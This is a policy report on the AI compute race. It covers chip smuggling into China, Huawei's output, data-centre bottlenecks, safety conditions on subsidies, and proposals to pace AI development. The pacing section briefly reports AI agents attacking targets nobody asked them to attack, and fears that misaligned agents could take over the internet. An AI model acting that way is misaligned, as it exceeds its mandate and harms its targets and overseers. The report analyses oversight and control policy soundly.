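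Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. It first added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to 530,000 on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese black-market dealers by the number of chips each sells, and got 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch thinks the share of smuggling that comes to light could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and it based its central guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

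Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so if most were Blackwells, such as the B200, the total would be closer to two million H100-equivalents. That is above Epoch's range, but Epoch's count stops at the end of 2025 and SemiAnalysis published its figure in December 2026.

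These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish their Chinese customers' usage. Even the lowest figure would cut the American advantage from 8.5 to one to about six to one. Rented chips may also have mattered for China's best models. Chris McGuire, a supporter of the controls, told CFR that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

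### Enforcement and the Megaspeed case

Enforcement begins with the companies that sell chips and servers, which must check who is buying and why. The Commerce Department can hold suspicious shipments and inspect the equipment after delivery. The Justice Department prosecutes people it can reach, and other governments sometimes help. Singapore arrested three people in 2025 over servers worth $390 million. But the goods often pass through several intermediaries, and reselling banned American chips is legal in China.

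The largest case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. By April 2026, prosecutors had accused several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips through a front company. On 8 December they extended the case to the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The new indictment charges Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, with using his businesses to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the smugglers allegedly kept non-working replicas to show inspectors after the real servers had left for China. No court has yet tested these claims.

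If the allegations are true, physical inspections are easy to defeat. The location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act would be harder to fool with replicas, which can't reply to a signal. The public record of smuggling also lags well behind events. Commerce had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

Megaspeed had already attracted attention because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 separately from the Supermicro servers. If the two schemes overlap, as the December indictment suggests they might, Epoch's total for known cases is too high.

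Other purchases are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled them into much larger contracts. Purchases this small can supply a military research project but barely change the national total.

### What China can make itself

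Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, the country's most advanced chip manufacturer, makes most of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

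Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch estimates that the 1.5 million chips get their memory from these sources:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

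Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce its own. If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied to it that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

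The lithography controls limit how densely Chinese chipmakers can pack transistors. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei makes up for some of this by putting more silicon in each package and connecting many more chips. Its latest system links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's usual fast network links 72. But congestion can delay data travelling between distant chips in such a large system, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how serious the problem is.

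Training on Huawei's chips has been difficult. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. But the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when running finished models, because memory speed then matters more. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it delivers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

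Chinese suppliers are nevertheless gaining share in their home market. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that they would make about half of the high-end AI chips sold in China in 2026. Bernstein analysts expect Nvidia's share to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also make AI chips, and they compete with Huawei for scarce memory. Chinese suppliers' gains in market share do not end the country's chip shortage.

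Beijing is partly responsible for Nvidia's decline. It has told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, while U.S. rules let Chinese customers use the H200 only inside China. A company that obeyed both governments could hardly use the H200.

### Has the shortage made Chinese models later?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and the lag has not clearly grown since the controls began. This does not show that the controls have failed, because the frontier moves so fast that a developer can have far less compute and still be only months behind. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year, and better methods have halved the amount needed for a given result about every eight months. Together these trends have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 13 every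 year. At that rate, a developer that uses the same methods with a ninth of the compute is only ten months behind.

National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual developers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which should produce a lag of about six months, close to the observed lag. This check is rough because it ignores distillation, which shortens the lag, and assumes both sides devote the same share of compute to training.

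CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national chip totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up. CSIS judged that China had enough to match American training runs that used about 100,000 chips. American capacity has since grown. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. CSIS expects a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. Even if China can gather enough chips for one competitive training run today, it may not be able to do so then.

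### Fewer deployed systems

The RAND article argues that a compute shortage hurts deployment more than it hurts the training of a few top models, and that it also leaves less compute for experiments and for a variety of companies.

Revenue is consistent with this account, as Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But Chinese companies also charge less and give many of their models away, so low revenue doesn't prove that they lack chips. The price of Kimi K3 is a better clue that they do. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for it, which is more than some versions of the leading American models cost.

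China's shortage of compute limits what Chinese companies and the Chinese state can run, but the controls do little to limit the use of Chinese models abroad. Once a Chinese company such as Moonshot publishes a model's weights, an American or European cloud company can run the model on its own Nvidia chips.

### Supporters, critics and the role of efficiency

Supporters of the controls point out that Chinese developers complain about a lack of chips. They also argue that the controls take time to work. Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 ban, Huawei had its stockpile of memory, and Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips abroad until November 2026. China has therefore never faced the full effect of the controls. This is a fair point, but supporters could use it to explain away any disappointing result unless they say when they expect the effects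 to appear.

They also warn about the effects of relaxing the controls. CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 licensing rule could allow up to one million. Even one million would exceed the compute Huawei is expected to make this year, and would raise China's end-of-2025 total by about half.

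Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, is the best-known critic of the controls. In 2025 he said that "export control was a failure" (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*), and in April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Futurum Group, *Escape Velocity*). He argues that the controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei, whose sales then fund better chips. Huang has an obvious financial interest, and his claims about enforcement have held up poorly. When he said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, the Commerce official in charge of export controls publicly contradicted him (Quartz).

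Huang is probably right that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips. But Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, long before the controls, and would have supported Huawei without them. His argument also applies much more to controls on Nvidia's chips, which send customers to Huawei, than to controls on chip-making equipment such as EUV machines, which limit what Huawei can make. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that without foreign tools China could not make even the small number of chips it makes now, and criticizes the Trump administration for doing almost nothing to tighten the equipment controls. A government that fears building up Huawei could therefore allow more chip exports while restricting equipment more tightly.

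Other critics think that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. Their main example is DeepSeek, whose models are cheap and capable. In testimony to a House committee in 2025, Allen traced some of DeepSeek's methods to its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had years of experience getting more out of its computers. DeepSeek might therefore have been efficient even without the controls. Efficient methods also help competitors that have more chips, especially when the inventor publishes them, as DeepSeek does. Efficiency can reduce the harm from a shortage, but it does not remove the advantage of having nine times as much compute.

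### What the controls cost

Nvidia's sales of H20s fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In the same quarter, its revenue from data-centre computing was $33.8 billion, 50% more than a year earlier. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell most of what it makes to other customers. The blogger thezvi uses this point to argue for the controls in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, saying that every chip sold to China is one that American customers don't get. Nvidia would lose more if supply caught up with demand, or if Huawei used its protected home market to win customers abroad.

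China can also retaliate, most effectively with raw materials. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the rich democracies as dominant in semiconductors and China as dominant in critical raw materials. China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Both metals are used in specialised chips.

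The dispute over rare earths in autumn 2025 was more serious. These metals go into the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many other products, and China refines most of the world's supply. In September, Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October, Beijing announced export controls on rare earths that also covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. In November, both governments suspended their measures for a year. Retaliation has already made Washington suspend one export control, and it could do so again.

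The controls also hurt third countries. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans, according to SemiAnalysis. The firm counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business would have served Chinese customers, which the rule was meant to prevent. But Malaysian and Thai companies that planned to serve other customers also lose business, and their governments have less reason to help American investigators.

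### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Effective controls would lower China's share, but so would a boom in American spending. In 2025 the four largest American spenders invested about nine times as much as China's main cloud companies, using the lower of two estimates of Chinese spending. If that estimate is right, the difference in spending alone could explain the whole compute gap.

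But spending also depends on what companies are allowed to buy, because a company that can't get good chips has less reason to build data centres. Chan told Congress that both the controls and a lack of capital hold Chinese laboratories back. For DeepSeek, at least, the chips seem to have mattered more. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

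The next two years should be more informative than the last four, because the memory stockpile is running out and the grace period for rented chips ends in February 2027. If supporters of the controls are right, Chinese models should come out less often and fall clearly more than eight months behind by 2028. If efficiency can replace chips, the lag should stay about the same while the compute gap grows. If Huang is right, Huawei's output should rise far above the 1% of Nvidia's that Epoch expects Chinese memory to support, and customers outside China should start choosing its chips.

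A wider gap could also be due to American companies' new defences against distillation. Comparing Chinese companies would help to separate this cause from the loss of compute. Those that trained their models on rented foreign chips have lost both the chips and much of the distilled data, while those with enough chips at home have lost only the data. If the first group falls behind the second, compute is the more likely cause.

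## Building computing capacity at home

Export controls limit a rival's compute. A country can also widen its lead, or narrow its lag, by building more data centres of its own. Most countries have no chip technology to withhold, so building is their only option. A data centre needs chips, land, permits, capital and a great deal of electricity.

### What a frontier data centre needs

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will use about as much electricity as Seattle, cover 875 acres and cost $32 billion to build and equip. Construction takes a few thousand workers around two years. About two thirds of the cost of such a site goes to servers and networks, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

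A company can order equipment, apply for permits and raise money at the same time, so the site's opening date depends on whichever takes longest. Most of the waiting times below come from the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The construction times are Epoch AI's, as reported in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

| Item | Typical time |
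|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory for the chips | Shortage until at least late 2027; a new chip factory takes about two years |
| Transformers | Two to three years |
| Gas turbines | About five years |
| Grid connection | As long as five to ten years in many places |
| Construction | Just over one year to 3.6 years |

Permit requirements vary by location. Backup generators and gas turbines need air-quality permits, and US law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution.

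Many American developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas power plants. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* calculates that they have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses, so that the site keeps running when a turbine fails or demand jumps. Turbines are also scarce, so the IEA doubts that this route is faster for the industry as a whole. Developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these projects.

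### How many chips a gigawatt can power

Suppose a site can draw one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) and runs Nvidia B200s, which Nvidia rates at up to 1,200 watts each. The other ratios below are Epoch AI's:

1. Cooling and power losses use part of the supply. A typical operator needs 1.4 watts at peak for every watt that reaches the computers, which leaves 714 megawatts for them.
2. Each AI chip also needs ordinary processors, memory and networking. These raise the power needed per chip by a factor of 1.74, to 2,088 watts.
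3. Dividing 714 megawatts by 2,088 watts gives about 342,000 chips.

Abilene can be used to check this estimate, because its builder, Crusoe, has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Nvidia chips of this generation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Epoch's preferred estimate is that a building draws 147 megawatts, or about 340,000 chips per gigawatt. But its estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts, so the true figure could be anywhere from 263,000 to 360,000 chips per gigawatt. Companies with very efficient cooling, such as Google, could fit in nearly 400,000.

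In 8-bit arithmetic, 342,000 B200s match about 780,000 H100s, or roughly 40% of the compute China had at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of full speed, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state safety laws, in about two days.

### Where the bottlenecks are

Memory supply limits how many AI chips the world can install. Analysts cited by the IEA think memory makers can supply enough for at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Which countries get those servers depends partly on electricity and permits.

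In the United States the main obstacle is getting power to the site. By December 2024, data centres and other large users had asked the Texas grid operator for 63 gigawatts of connections. By January 2026 the total was more than 230 gigawatts, compared with the state's record demand of 85. Developers will never build many of these projects, but the operator has to study them all. The country as a whole has enough electricity. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is only about 5% of average US generation.

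The same 30 gigawatts would be 2.5% of China's generation, 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. A European country could therefore power a few very large sites, but it could not match the American expansion without a much bigger electricity system. Europe's data centre capacity has also grown more slowly than the world average for a decade, and long waits for grid connections make it hard to catch up.

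China has plenty of electricity and too few chips. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than twice as much as the United States. Since 2019, China has added over 2,500 terawatt-hours of yearly generation, compared with 221 in the United States. Chan told Congress that the main near-term bottleneck was the capacity to manufacture advanced chips, while Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Huawei's is memory, and neither identifies electricity as the bottleneck.

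Chinese power is also cheaper, at an average of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour compared with $0.18 in the United States. But Chinese chips need about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same computation, which cancels out the difference in average price. Huawei's data centre at Horinger gets 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 480 per megawatt, while the B200s in the example give about 1,090. In Dallas, where electricity costs $0.06 to $0.08, an American operator pays less for electricity per computation than a Chinese one.

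The price of electricity matters much less than its availability. A difference of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour comes to about $880 million a year for a one-gigawatt site that cost about $30 billion to build. China's advantage is that it can connect new sites without waiting for power. If it could buy or make many more chips, it could run them immediately, which makes the chip controls more important to the American lead.

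The Chinese state supports data centres by setting benchmark electricity prices, and state-owned utilities often absorb the cost when energy prices rise. Under a programme called "East Data, West Compute", it has also upgraded the fibre-optic network so that data centres in the energy-rich west can serve the coastal cities. The IEA reports that China registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each in 2025. However, state support hasn't made construction unusually fast. According to Epoch AI, land clearing at Horinger began in October 2023 and the first building opened in June 2025, about 20 months later. Officials including President Xi have also warned against wasteful overbuilding, and developers have since cancelled many projects.

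### What government programmes have delivered

The Trump administration has concentrated on permits and land. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres, and the U.S. Department of Energy chose four federal sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private developers. The department has since picked a contractor, Amentum, to negotiate with over the South Carolina site, but this is not yet a lease, according to its *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project*.

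Federal help explains little of the American building boom. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the boom began before Trump's order. Most sites are on private land, where local zoning boards, state regulators and utilities decide what happens. States have offered more direct support, and at least 37 had tax incentives for data centres by late 2025.

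Public research computing is tiny compared with private computing. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that began in 2024, gives academics time on government supercomputers and on machines lent by companies. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, and the group's report is due by January 2027.

The European Union has the most ambitious public programme. The think tank interface describes plans for 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and small companies access to compute, and five "gigafactories" for training frontier models. A €20 billion fund is to pay about a third of the gigafactories' capital costs, which implies total investment of around €60 billion. By comparison, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

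| Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer | 5,400 |
| EU AI factory (maximum) | 25,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 |
| EU gigafactory (minimum) | 100,000 |
| One building at Abilene | 114,000 |
| One-gigawatt site with B200s | 780,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | About 1.2 million |

Some AI factories are running, including one around the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The Commission had not chosen any gigafactory sites by the start of 2026, so at normal construction speeds the first is unlikely to open before 2027 or 2028. A gigafactory of the minimum size would have as much compute as xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch AI projects that the largest training run in late 2027 will need 25 times as much. The gigafactories could still help European companies adapt open models and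 serve their own customers.

Britain has created AI growth zones, areas where the government promises faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. The government named the first, at Culham in Oxfordshire, in 2025 and has added others in northern England, Wales and Scotland. The number of planned projects has grown substantially, but the zones can't shorten the wait for transformers or turbines.

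India's national AI mission had made about 38,000 chips available to researchers and start-ups by late 2025, for around 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour each, well below commercial rates. Singapore, which is short of land and power, stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and many companies that could not build there went to Malaysia instead. Singapore has now invited applications for 200 megawatts of new capacity, about a fifth of the capacity of the site in the example.

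### What a host country gains

Malaysia and the Gulf states host large data centres but have no frontier AI developer. They get construction work, some permanent jobs, tax revenue and perhaps a stronger power grid. IFP, which wants the United States to keep the most advanced AI data centres, points to the economic value that goes to frontier companies. Most of that value leaves the host country if those companies are foreign.

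Hosting also barely speeds up AI for local users. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. A Japanese company can therefore use a model in Texas almost as easily as one in Osaka, as long as the American government and the model's owner allow it.

Whether foreign-owned computing capacity protects a host country from being cut off from AI depends on who controls the machines. The host can tax them, regulate them and, in an emergency, seize them. It could then run open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which would protect it from losing all access to AI. But it would not have the weights of the closed models, and it would depend on foreign suppliers for replacement chips. The owner also remains subject to its home government. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that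 French data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

This dependence remains even under local ownership, since Washington's November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a Malaysian company. A host country that wants a secure supply of compute would still do better to own part of the capacity, or at least have a contract that reserves some for its hospitals, utilities and armed forces. Hosting can also make a country a target. The IEA notes that data centres have come under attack in conflict zones, and the Middle East has almost ten gigawatts of planned projects.

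### Voters, electricity bills and investors

Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited by JPMorganChase. Residents object to noise, water use and the risk of higher electricity bills. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion.

The midterm elections of November 2026 strengthened the opponents of data centres. By the day after the election, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Edmond, Oklahoma, then extended its ban on new projects until June 2027. Newsweek found that the lawmakers who had supported data centres most strongly were the most likely to lose (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). This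 does not prove that their support for data centres caused their defeats, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress and Republicans were losing for many reasons.

Data Center Watch (2026), in *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, found that 78% of the newly elected members of Congress favour regulating or restricting data centres. Most of them want conditions on construction, and only 16% support a ban or moratorium at any level of government. Trump can also veto federal limits until January 2029. The states are a more immediate obstacle, because 35% of the governors elected support bans or moratoriums. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) expect the Democratic victories in governors' races to slow construction. Some projects will move to more permissive states, which will delay them.

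Data centres can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills, depending on how much spare capacity the utility has. When supply is tight, a large new customer can force the utility to build power plants and lines, and other customers may have to share the cost. A steady new customer can lower bills if the utility has capacity to spare, because fixed costs are spread over more sales. State regulators can protect households by making data centres pay for the grid upgrades they cause, and can offer earlier connections to sites that agree to use less power when demand peaks. These measures cost developers relatively little, so a government that wants more compute has good reason to adopt them before voters demand a ban.

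Funding has become less certain too. The largest cloud companies used to build with their own cash, but in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that five of them would be investing more than their operating cash flow by the third quarter. In August, Epoch still thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit, judging from Anthropic's plans. According to the IEA, "neo-clouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing power, had already lost almost all the market value they had gained since March 2025 by February 2026, and the largest cloud companies' value had stopped growing. Shareholders were concerned about the huge cost of data centres and unsure how much AI would earn. If lenders lose confidence too, companies that depend on borrowing will have to stop building first, while Microsoft or Google can continue for some time.

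### Attaching safety conditions to support

A government that offers land, permits, power or computing time can ask for safety measures in return. President Biden's executive order of January 2025 offered federal land for AI data centres on conditions that included strong security and assessments of the national security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked it in July 2025 when he issued his own order.

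Security standards suit this approach best. A company can shield rooms, separate networks and control entry far more cheaply if it plans for these measures when designing a building than if it adds them after the building opens. A lease could require protection against a given class of attacker, such as RAND's security level 4, and let the government inspect the site.

Testing before access is more complicated, because the model doesn't exist when a developer asks for compute to train it. A public cluster could release its computing time in stages, granting the first share after tests of the developer's previous model and each further share after tests of the model in training. This would let the government stop a dangerous project during training, a power that the American state laws don't provide because they mostly apply at release.

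A government could instead reserve computing time for safety research. Reserving 5% of the one-gigawatt site would give outside researchers about 39,000 H100-equivalents, more than an EU AI factory has. They would still need access to frontier models to study the most capable systems.

These conditions bind only companies that want the support, so the EU can ask more of a European start-up than the US government can of Google. A developer that can finance a $30 billion site itself will refuse demanding terms unless the government offers something the developer can't buy elsewhere, such as a quick grid connection.

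### Does cheaper compute make developers safer?

Most support for data centres makes compute cheaper without attaching safety conditions. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled how developers would use cheaper compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning a fixed prize, but a disaster cancels the prize and harms every developer. In the main version of the model, even a developer that loses the race can cause a disaster.

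If a developer spends an amount P of compute on performance and S on safety, its performance p and its odds s of avoiding a disaster are

p = B × P^β and s = A × S^α / p^θ.

A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how much extra compute improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ), so more compute makes a developer less safe if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and his co-authors found that, among identical developers, a higher price for compute improves safety only under this same condition.

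If α and β are both 0.5, the cutoff for θ is 1. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of nine to one) and doubles its compute without changing the split. Its odds fall to 6.4 to one (86%) if θ is 2, and rise to 10.7 to one (91%) if θ is 0.5. A tax break for every American laboratory could therefore increase or reduce safety.

Subsidising only one developer can have a different effect. A large enough subsidy makes that developer almost perfectly safe, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use its cheap compute for safety. A moderate subsidy may make things worse. Subsidising a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rival may also backfire, because the rival responds by cutting corners on safety. Subsidising a much more cautious developer is reliably the better choice only in the version where only the winner can cause a disaster.

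The result for very large subsidies holds only if a developer gains nothing from better performance once it is sure to win. Real companies earn more from better models even without a competitor, so they would probably not use all the cheap compute for safety. The model also assumes that developers choose only once, and Jensen and colleagues tested their claims on selected numbers without proving them. Above all, nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that language models become more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grow, but polite refusals are weak evidence of whether a far more capable system would stay under control. They did not analyze the idea of selling cheap compute in exchange for safety commitments, leaving it to later research.

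### Does more capacity feed the race?

People who want AI to advance more slowly have another reason to distrust subsidies. More data centres allow larger training runs and more experiments, which shorten the time left for safety research. A rival government may also see a rapid build-up as preparation for a rush to superintelligence and respond with its own. The model supports this objection if θ is high, because cheap compute would then lower safety even if the rival didn't respond.

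The usual reply is that a country with much more compute than its rival can use part of it for testing and safety research and still keep up. Compute also earns money when developers use it to serve customers, so a country can build data centres without using them all to train stronger models.

Commercial capacity is seldom spare, which weakens the reply. A company that has borrowed billions to build a data centre has to sell its output or use it to beat competitors. If chips last five years, setting aside a tenth of the one-gigawatt site would cost nearly $400 million a year in equipment depreciation, before electricity. A leading developer could afford that, but it would give its American competitors an advantage unless they did the same. The reply is therefore much stronger when a government pays for the reserved share or requires every large developer to set one aside.

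## Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei called for pacing in September 2026 after two developments that summer. AI systems had begun to do much more of the research that produces their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a stronger group of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cyberattacks, but that researchers could now use an extra year or two to study these problems in stronger models.

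Pacing means developing stronger models at less than maximum speed while companies go on selling the models they have, whereas a pause stops development until someone allows it to resume. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, and compares pacing to "flattening the curve". Pacing need not include safety standards, so a politician who dislikes testing rules could still support it to give hospitals, banks and software companies more time to prepare. Leicht thinks the industry might prefer it too, since politicians who feel overtaken by AI may resort to cruder measures, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

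### What each design would limit

Leicht sorts the proposals into input limits, which restrict the resources that go into research; safety gates, which delay development until a company meets a standard; and speed limits, which cap how much progress can happen at a time. He would combine all three in sequence.

The AI Futures Project has published two proposals for limiting how AI companies use their compute. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that each company use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed capping capability research directly. The company in its example uses about 66% of its compute for capability research, counting customer traffic that it later trains on. Larsen and Dean estimate that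 a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent disaster and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

A company could evade the cap by labelling capability research as safety work. To prevent this, Larsen and Dean propose that the company log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

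A cap on the size of single training runs would be simpler, but it could miss many frontier models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer, according to a disclosure by Anthropic's chief architect reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap at 10²⁶, the threshold in the American state laws, would not have restricted them.

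Other designs limit which models may do AI research. Amodei proposes that after training a much stronger model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland and colleagues suggest using only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

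A small calculation gives an idea of what these waits would do. Suppose AI does all the research, progress is proportional to the ability of the models doing it, and without any wait their ability doubles every three months. With a wait of w months, the models doing the research are weaker than the newest ones by a factor of 2^(w/D), where D is the new doubling time in months. Progress slows by the same factor, so

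D = 3 × 2^(w/D).

The last column below is for a rival that starts eight months behind, has no waiting period, and doubles its models' ability every three months without copying anything.

| Wait | Doubling time | Rival overtakes after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | Never |
| 14 days | 3.3 months | About 7 years |
| 60 days | 4.2 months | 29 months |
| 90 days | 4.7 months | 22 months |
| Nine months | 7.2 months | 14 months |

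A wait slows progress most when AI research is accelerating rapidly. If ability would otherwise double every month, a 90-day wait would slow progress by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.6 in the table. The effect would be smaller at present, because people still do part of the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would without it. Banning all such help would therefore only about halve the speed, and a wait would slow progress less than a ban, because researchers could still use an older model.

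A rule that makes a company wait before using a new model for AI research has a loophole if the company can sell the model during the wait. If Anthropic had to wait 90 days but launched a model after six weeks of internal use, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, foreign developers could use it for AI research about seven weeks before Anthropic could. tilmanr and Schaeffer already list help from American models as one source of Chinese capability. The rule would also have to restrict what customers do with the model.

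### Limits based on perplexity

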